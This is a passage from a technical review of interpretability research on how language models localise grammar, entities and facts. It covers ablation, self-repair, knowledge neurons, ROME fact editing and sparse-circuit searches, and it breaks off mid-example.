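A small set of units can still be spread across a network. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) searched Llama-3-8B for units that help determine whether the next word will be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They collected unfinished sentences in which the next word almost had to belong to one of these classes. For each sentence, they found the most influential 5% of units in every layer. For each word class, they kept the hundred units per layer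 that appeared most often in that top 5%, then discarded any that showed no significant preference among the classes.

That left 5,228 of the 458,752 units searched, or 1.1%. Disabling them changed the class of the predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random units. The effect was largest for adjectives, at 59.2%, and smallest for nouns, at 22.3%.

The units were spread across all 32 layers, with 84 to 231 in each, partly because the method selected a quota of candidates from every layer. The experiment therefore shows that a set of units scattered across layers can have a large effect, but not that grammar depends on units in every layer.

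It is also unclear how specialised the units are. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled the units for all four classes together, so the result cannot show whether the model would still produce nouns without its verb units. In the layer they examined more closely, some units belonged to one word class and others to several. Random units are also a weak comparison, because most of them have little influence on anything. A stricter comparison would have used the units discarded in the last step, which were influential but had no clear preference for a word class. If disabling those had changed the predictions just as often, the 5,228 units would be important in general rather than for grammar in particular.

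### Single units for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for something much closer to a grandmother cell. They took 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities and wrote short prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". After standardising the activations, they gave every feed-forward unit a score:

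stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about one entity, so a unit scores high if it responds to that entity strongly and consistently. The researchers treated the highest-scoring unit as the candidate "entity cell". In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

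Suppressing a candidate unit often caused something like the selective amnesia in Lettvin's story. With the Obama unit suppressed, a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidates, the model lost much of its recall of the corresponding entity without breaking down in general.

Yona and colleagues multiplied each unit's activation by a negative number, down to −3, instead of switching the unit off. Multiplying by −3 reverses the unit's usual effect on later layers and makes it three times as strong. A model with several sources of information about Obama might manage without one of them but still fail when that one contradicts the rest. The test therefore shows that a single unit can strongly affect what the model recalls, but not that the model needs that unit.

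The activation test replaced the name in each question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the model's internal state at the X to an average over many entities, and then activated one unit. It included only the 109 questions for which a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next words when the name was present. Activating the matching unit brought a correct answer back into the top five for 63.3% of these questions. The average state alone did so for 1.8%, as did activating a different entity's unit. One unit was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and activating several raised this only to 42.

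The 63.3% figure is probably too high, because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the unit's normal departure from the average, and kept whichever worked best. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and that a fixed strength would be a fairer test. Still, 63.3% is far above 1.8%, and a unit with no special connection to Obama seems unlikely to lead the model to his wife's name. The result does not settle whether such a unit stores the facts or only gives access to them.

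It is also somewhat unclear what the units represent. One unit ranked highest for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, another for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers recorded activations at the last piece of each name, and the names in each pair end in the same word, so these units may be responding to that word. But detecting a single string of letters would not explain why most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same unit as the correct spelling, or why "FBI" shared a unit with its full name, as did "Paris" in several scripts.

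The effects were weaker in most other models. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top unit for 190 of the 200 entities. But in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 40 candidates each passed the suppression test, and only five of those also passed the activation test. In OLMo-7B, 37 candidates passed the suppression test and 23 of those also passed the activation test, but suppressing a unit also harmed recall of the control entity. Single units with such strong effects exist for many famous entities in at least one family of models, but they are not a general feature of how language models handle names.

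### Self-repair

Ablations of language models often do less damage than expected because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this in experiments on factual recall, where disrupting one attention layer caused another to compensate. Surprisingly, the effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, which would have been an obvious reason for them to develop this redundancy. The paper also describes late feed-forward layers that lower the score of whichever next word is currently most likely.

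*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair after the ablation of individual attention heads. Each head contributes directly to the score of the correct next word. If a head's direct contribution falls by 2 after an ablation but the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. The experiments, which included a run over a million words and word fragments in the model Pythia-1B, found imperfect self-repair for many heads in later layers. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no later attention or feed-forward layer could compensate.

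Rescaling partly explains why removing an attention head can weaken the right answer by less than the head contributed. A language model adds up the contributions of all its layers, then rescales the total before reading off an answer. Suppose the total is 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in a direction at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so after rescaling to length 1 the answer's part is 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 2 to the answer leaves 4 and 8. At the old scale the answer's part would fall to 0.4, but the new total is only 8.9 long, so it falls to 0.45. Rescaling therefore offsets about a quarter of the drop, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head.

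In other cases, the remaining units do substitute for the ones removed. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, when the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately.

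An ablation with no effect is therefore ambiguous. The unit may be irrelevant, it may normally do important work that other units take over when it is removed, or it may be a backup that contributes only when another unit fails. Gong and colleagues proved that measuring the intact model more carefully cannot resolve this ambiguity when a backup is perfectly dormant. They constructed a case in which a backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when removed, so any score based on those measurements must rate them equally.

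Their remedy is to measure every candidate twice:

growth = effect of removing the candidate after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it while they are present

An irrelevant head has no effect before or after the other heads are removed, and a head that is always important has much the same effect both times, so only a backup's effect should grow strongly. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. Removing other groups of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so the growth is a response to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. In eight other models, adding the heads this method selected gave a more complete account of the task than adding random ones. The method's main limitation is that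 someone must already know which heads to remove first.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. In their account, the parts that seem to compensate were working against the ablated part all along, and the ablation only releases that opposition. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a nearly identical one of the opposite truth value. They first identified one or two "core" units in each model that strongly affected the verdict. Then, instead of simply removing the core's signal, they varied it by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at 0 it is halfway between its activations for the true and the false statement, and at −1 it has the activation for the opposite statement. They propose that the contribution of a later component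 to the right verdict follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core, and γ is the strength of its connection to the core. A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the normal model, which counts against the right verdict. If a researcher removes the core's signal, the component contributes +1. To someone who tried only that ablation, it would look like a backup that turns on when the core's signal is lost, although its connection to the core never changed.

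Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. In the GPT-2 task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The feed-forward layers in *The Hydra Effect* that push down the most likely word would also count as counterweights, because they have less to push down once an ablation has lowered that word's score.

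One result from Gong and colleagues seems to favour true backups, but counterweights could also explain it. After removing the three main heads, they held the heads their method had selected at their normal outputs, and the preference for the right name fell sharply. The change in those heads therefore sustains the answer. Holding a counterweight at its normal level would have the same effect, because it would keep opposing a signal that was no longer there. Testing several doses could separate the two accounts, since a backup should stay flat until the signal has dropped far enough and then rise. The straight lines favour counterweights in the cases Ahmad and colleagues examined, though the lines hold only between −1 and 1.

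The dose scale also helps explain why replacement values matter so much. When Han and colleagues substitute activations from the alternative input, the dose is −1, a full reversal, whereas the dose from substituting zeros or averages depends on the data. Yona and colleagues' negative multipliers likewise go beyond removal. Larger losses under these methods need not mean that the units are more important.

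The same caution applies to the core units. Giving them the opposite statement's activation removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the models' preference for the right verdict, and in Llama-3-8B the core was a single unit. But if the effect is proportional to the size of the change in activation, removing the signal without reversing it would reduce the preference by only about half as much, and roughly three quarters of it would depend on the rest of the network. Ahmad and colleagues also searched among components that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "false", so the core may have more to do with choosing between two answer words than with distinguishing true statements from false ones.

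## Evidence from editing stored facts

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer must come from its weights, because it is not in the prompt and the weights are all that the network keeps from training. Researchers can directly test whether such a fact is stored in particular weights by changing only those weights. They then check whether the model names a different city for the Space Needle but gives the same answers as before about other landmarks.

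A fact is much narrower than a category such as cats, so finding where a model stores one fact would not show that categories are localised too. But facts are a favourable case for localism, because information about other towers would not help a model predict that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Sharing units therefore brings less benefit for facts like this than for animals that resemble one another.

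### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

The localist case, as researchers built it between 2020 and 2022, rests on the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a transformer, the usual design for language models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described such a layer as a memory made of keys and values:

output = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ)vₙ

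Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, kᵢ (the key) lists the weights leading into unit i, and vᵢ (the value) lists the weights leading out of it. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. When x resembles a unit's key, the unit becomes active and adds its value to the output, which makes some next words more likely and others less. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layers this way, typically with four times as many units as x has numbers.

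Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 units in each feed-forward layer. They sampled ten units per layer and gave graduate students the 25 pieces of training text that activated each unit most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 units. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. In the upper layers, the word a unit's value vector promoted most matched the next word in its top example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

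The same experiments also gave reasons to doubt that each memory has its own unit. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per unit. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual unit. When a unit's top prediction did match the layer's, the word was usually a very common one, such as "the" or "of".

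Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and looked for the units behind particular facts. They used BERT, an early language model with 36,864 feed-forward units, and gave it sentences to complete, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each unit by raising its activation a from zero to its normal value ā in 20 steps and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

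score = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα = P(ā) − P(0)

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The score therefore equals the amount by which the probability would fall if that one unit were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept only the units that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to exclude units that responded to the wording of a sentence.

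This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average lay between two and five. Better evidence of specificity is that two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of only 0.09 knowledge neurons. Two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23. Some sharing was inevitable because the data set had 27,738 facts, and giving each one four neurons of its own would take about three times as many neurons as BERT has.

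Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active units had almost no effect. The method therefore found units that affect the answer, but they were far from necessary, since about 70% of the original probability remained without them.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the vector for the old answer from the outgoing weights of about four units and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random units. In another test, they set the outgoing weights of 20 units to zero to erase a whole relation. Doing this for places of birth doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the right word, on that relation and raised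 it by only 1.1% on others. For places of work, perplexity rose by 141% on that relation and 10% on others.

### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made the strongest case that facts have a location. Their method of finding it, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
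- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one layer and one word. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more those activations matter.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's state at a single position, the last piece of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers accounted for much more of the recovery at that position than attention did, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the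 model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Tracing concerns activations, so they then tested the weights by rewriting a fact in one feed-forward layer. Their method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they first compute a key k*, the layer's average pattern of activation at the end of the words "Space Needle" in 50 different contexts. Next they search for a value v*, an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally they change W, the matrix of the layer's outgoing weights:

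W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*, so the layer now responds to the Space Needle with the new value. The matrix C records which activations commonly occur together in Wikipedia text, and it directs the change away from patterns that other memories use. "Rank-one" means the change to each weight is the product of two numbers, one for its row and one for its column.

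When we deleted q from the four-weight network that stored p, q and r, we used a simple case of this edit. If we set k* = q and v* = 0 and ignore C, the formula subtracts q/4 from the weights, which removes q without disturbing p or r.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. It made the new answer more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Editing knowledge neurons in the same model had little effect, with the new answer more probable in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without an edit.

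These edits worked best at the location tracing had identified, which was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. They also worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle does not change its output for prompts about Seattle's iconic landmark, which takes a second edit. ROME therefore changes an association from a subject to an answer, which is less than a person would mean by knowing the fact.

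Even if the location is right, it is a whole layer rather than a small set of units. A rank-one edit can slightly change every outgoing weight in the layer, and Meng and colleagues contrasted this view with the earlier one that each unit is a memory. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Their account of storage within a layer is therefore close to the distributed memory that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

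### Edits that work in the wrong place

If tracing finds where a fact is, editing that fact should work best at the layer where its own trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. Many of the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually made their edits. For each fact and each of several layers, Hase and colleagues compared the strength of the trace with the success of a ROME edit:

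rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger traces there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the traces raised this to 94.8%. Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

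Nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for the traces to explain and could have hidden a real relationship. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured success on reworded prompts and on similar subjects, with other editing methods, and in GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and across all these variants the traces explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The results of both papers support middle layers as good places to edit on average, but they conflict on whether a fact's own trace helps to choose its layer, which is the claim that matters for localisation.

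Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, reached a similar result with a different method. They scored the weights of Llama-2-7B and GPT-J using a version of Dai's method, then retrained only the top-scoring 1% or so on the new facts. Between 97.75% and 99.90% of edits succeeded, depending on the model and the data. Edits in the feed-forward layers did best, but accuracy was high in many layers, and in attention as well. Choosing the weights from only 200 facts, about a quarter of the data set, gave better overall results than using all of them and disturbed other facts less. Li and colleagues inferred that similar facts lie in similar places. An equally good explanation is that the selected weights strongly influence answers in general. The selection was also large, since 1% of a model with 7 billion parameters is about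 70 million weights.

Hase and colleagues explain such results by proposing that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, suppose ten layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle" and nothing to the score for "Paris". An edit to an eleventh layer, which had contributed to neither, can add 15 to "Paris" and change the answer from "Seattle" to "Paris". The edit succeeds even though that layer never held the old fact, and the ten contributions to "Seattle" remain in the weights.

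A successful edit shows that certain weights can control an answer and, if similar subjects keep their old answers, that this control can be precise. It does not show that those weights stored the old fact, or that editing other weights would not have worked as well. Pure removal is somewhat better evidence, because setting weights to zero cannot write in a new answer. The erased relations in BERT are therefore better evidence of location than the rewritten facts in GPT-2 XL, although they concern whole relations and the result depends on zero being a harmless replacement. The strictest test removes knowledge that training confined to known weights from the start.

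### Influence and storage

Removing weights or units does not settle what they contributed. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) questioned whether knowledge neurons have much to do with knowledge, and a later replication in *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives a reason for the doubt. It applied Dai's scoring method to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 units, and listed the 20 highest-scoring units for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight units each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. If the highest-scoring units stored particular facts, a prompt about a capital city and a prompt about a planet should have had different lists.

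Setting a prompt's 20 units to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh argues that these units push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied. On this view, Dai's method finds units that influence the answer but do not store the fact.

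The rise is puzzling, though. By Dai's formula, removing a single unit with a high positive score lowers the probability of the right answer. Removing 20 units together could raise it only if they interact strongly or if the ranking included units with large negative scores, and Balogh does not say which is the case. The experiment is also small, covering 20 prompts and one layer of one model with 124 million parameters. It is more relevant to Dai's units, most of which were in BERT's top layers, than to the middle layers that Meng and colleagues edited. Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers in a way that the last layer does not.

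Larger models have given the opposite result. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a newer method to find knowledge neurons in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 45%. However, the neurons were also active when none of the inputs involved the relations they supposedly stored, so they affected the answers but were not specific to those relations. Removing a single feature, which combines many neurons, did about three times as much damage as removing a single neuron.

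The distinction between influence and storage also applies to the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found. Activating or suppressing the Obama unit changes how well a model recalls facts about him, but so does adding the word "Obama" to the prompt or removing it, and the word doesn't store those facts. The unit may only identify the subject of the question for later layers, which then retrieve the answer. Alternatively, its outgoing weights may encode several facts, from which later layers select the relevant one. Both accounts predict what Yona and colleagues observed, but they differ on the effect of damaging the later layers. This would destroy the facts themselves on the first account, but only the means of reading them out on the second.

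Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, met the same difficulty in much larger models. They studied GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which each layer has 128 experts and sends each piece of text to only eight of them. They asked the same obscure questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly than when it failed. This produced about 20 experts per question, out of some 6,000. They then switched those experts off and asked again:

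| Experts switched off | Right answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Right answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row makes this unusually good evidence of selectivity, because the experts for one question hardly mattered for another. This is partly because Bandarkar and colleagues had excluded experts that many questions used. The experts were not sufficient, since making the model more likely to use them in languages where it had failed did not help, perhaps because the earlier layers had not supplied what they needed. The sets are also not very compact. An expert in GLM-4.5-Air has roughly 17 million parameters, so 20 of them have about 350 million, and the experts for these questions were spread fairly evenly across the layers that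 the researchers searched.

Bandarkar and colleagues say that their method finds experts that matter for retrieving a fact but cannot show whether those experts store it. Some answers that stayed correct after the ablations may have reached the output by another route, since switching experts off occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one. For GLM-4.5-Air, only 18% of the questions became unanswerable in every language. The ablations were also much less effective for questions that a model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Because the method needs some wrong answers for comparison, it cannot locate a fact that a model gets right in every language.

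## Evidence from small subnetworks that suffice for a task

Most of the experiments so far removed a few units and measured what the network lost. A sufficiency test instead ablates everything except a chosen set S and checks whether the network can still do the task, meaning that V(S) is close to V(N). Researchers call a subnetwork that passes this test a circuit. The choice of replacement value matters even more here than when one unit is ablated, because nearly every unit is fixed at its replacement value.

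Researchers cannot test every possible subnetwork, so they use an optimisation procedure to search for a small one that suffices for the task. The result depends on the search procedure as well as on the network.

### Networks trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to build language models in which small circuits would be easy to find. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started training with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number allowed. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over more units than necessary.

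The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node was a single unit or one of the channels through which the model's layers read and write. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training data. The weights stayed fixed while an optimiser adjusted the switches to minimise this sum:

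task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

The task loss is low when the circuit gives the right continuation a high probability, and k is the penalty for each node kept. For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It includes an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position and copies a "value" from the position whose key best matches the query.

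1. The model reads the opening quotation mark and passes its representation to the first feed-forward layer.
2. Two units in that layer respond. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second unit's signal as its value. The query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text inside the string.
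4. The head copies the value to the end of the string, where a positive number favours a double closing mark and a negative number a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted its training data equally well. In a test of whether a circuit's nodes were necessary, ablating only those nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

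These circuits are therefore small, sufficient and necessary, but it is less clear that they are selective. The two units and the attention channels in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. Only some of its nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

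The best evidence that the circuits describe the full model comes from a task about nested lists, in which the model must decide whether to close one bracket or two. In the circuit for this task, one channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages that signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among a hundred give 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit would be unlikely to predict a new error in the whole network if it were merely an artefact of the search.

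At a fixed size, sparser models are less capable. A larger model can make up for this, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. OpenAI hopes either to make the training more efficient or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made an early attempt at extraction. They trained a sparse model together with a translation between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more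 likely to produce the other mark.

Most of the weights in sparse models are still hard to interpret. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated system that writes a short account of when a given weight matters and checks it on new text. The system found adequate accounts for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and for 5–9% in two dense ones.

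### Single units in an ordinary language model

Ordinary models may not have the compact circuits found in specially trained ones. Many researchers suspect that ordinary models store features in overlapping combinations of units (superposition), so they build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than from units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the autoencoder is necessary.

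Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder sentences another noun comes between the subject and its verb. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, two measures describe a circuit:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m in the full model − m with nothing)

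completeness = (m with everything except the circuit − m with nothing) / (m in the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every candidate node is frozen at its average. Faithfulness measures sufficiency and should be 1. Completeness measures necessity and, confusingly, should be 0. Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.4 without the circuit. The circuit then has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1.

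About 200 of the model's 458,752 feed-forward units, or about 0.04%, were enough to bring both measures close to perfect. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons had put units at a disadvantage in two ways. First, researchers had measured the output of each feed-forward layer, which mixes the contributions of all its units. Measuring the units' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they had used a less accurate method to estimate how much each unit affects the answer. A better method closed the rest of the gap between units and sparse autoencoder features.

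This is good evidence that a narrow grammatical choice depends on a small fraction of the units, but the circuit doesn't do the whole task. Only feed-forward units counted as nodes, so the attention heads, which can carry information from the subject to the verb, kept running. Mean ablation also preserved information that the test sentences share, such as that a verb comes next. Both measures cover only agreement, so they don't show whether the same 200 units are needed for other things.

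Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model trained for conversation answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential units and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one unit from the group for capitals switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The intermediate steps seem to have fairly specific locations. However, the researchers chose the groups by hand, and changing the activation of a few units in a working model does not show that those units would suffice by themselves.

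### Several circuits for the same task

A network can contain more than one set of connections that suffices for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each gave the right name every time. Removing either one from the full model lowered its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

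Each set therefore appears both sufficient and necessary, as in the toy network that Hadad and colleagues described. But the evidence for necessity is weaker than it looks, because the search favoured sets whose removal damaged the model, and because the researchers ablated connections by setting them to zero, which can itself cause damage.

After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but those 11 connections alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it did find good ones when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. GPT-2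 therefore seems to have a very small path that handles most of these sentences, and other paths that can handle each order of the names without it.

Circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which the model must produce D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". Some circuits came from groups of common words and others from groups of rare ones. The connections differed, but circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two searches can therefore find different sets of connections because each adds different dispensable ones to much the same core.

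A common way to score a circuit keeps every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. In the same experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this method could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. When a circuit scores well under this method, the circuit tested may be much larger than the one reported.

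### Circuits that the full model does not use

A search may also find a circuit that solves a task in a way the full model never does. In 2026 a researcher repeated the work on weight-sparse models using small models trained on simple stories. The main comparison mostly held up, since sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones. But the pruning method also found circuits for a nonsensical task.

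In the ordinary version of the task, the model had to continue a phrase like "when Leo went outside," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The stories gave the model no reason to learn this rule, but a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, which suggests that circuit size carries some information. However, because the method can find a 30-node circuit for a rule the model never learned, finding a circuit of similar size for another task does not establish that the model learned that task.

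Some nodes also changed their roles after pruning. One node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit. In a circuit for the pronoun task, an attention head that normally attended to the name instead spread its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still worked because it used only values that were large for names and close to zero for other words.

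The most practical test was whether the circuits worked on new sentences. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, where matching the first name gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model could not have relied only on the second name, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 found circuits that did well on the original sentences, but many of these failed almost completely when the genders matched, evidently because they used the second name's gender instead of the first's.

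This is stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. The replication also set ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values. Using averages produced larger circuits, which may have been more faithful, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Rescaling was another problem. It partly hides the loss of a single attention head, and with most nodes off it amplified the remaining signal. Holding the rescaling at its normal setting made the circuits much larger. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that mean ablation was an imperfect test. These objections apply less to their result on long lists, because it predicted a mistake in the complete model.

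### How parts that cancel can mislead

One reason a search can find an unfaithful circuit is that parts of a network may cancel one another. Suppose three parts contribute to the score for the right answer, and the network answers correctly when the total is positive:

2 + 5 − 5 = 2

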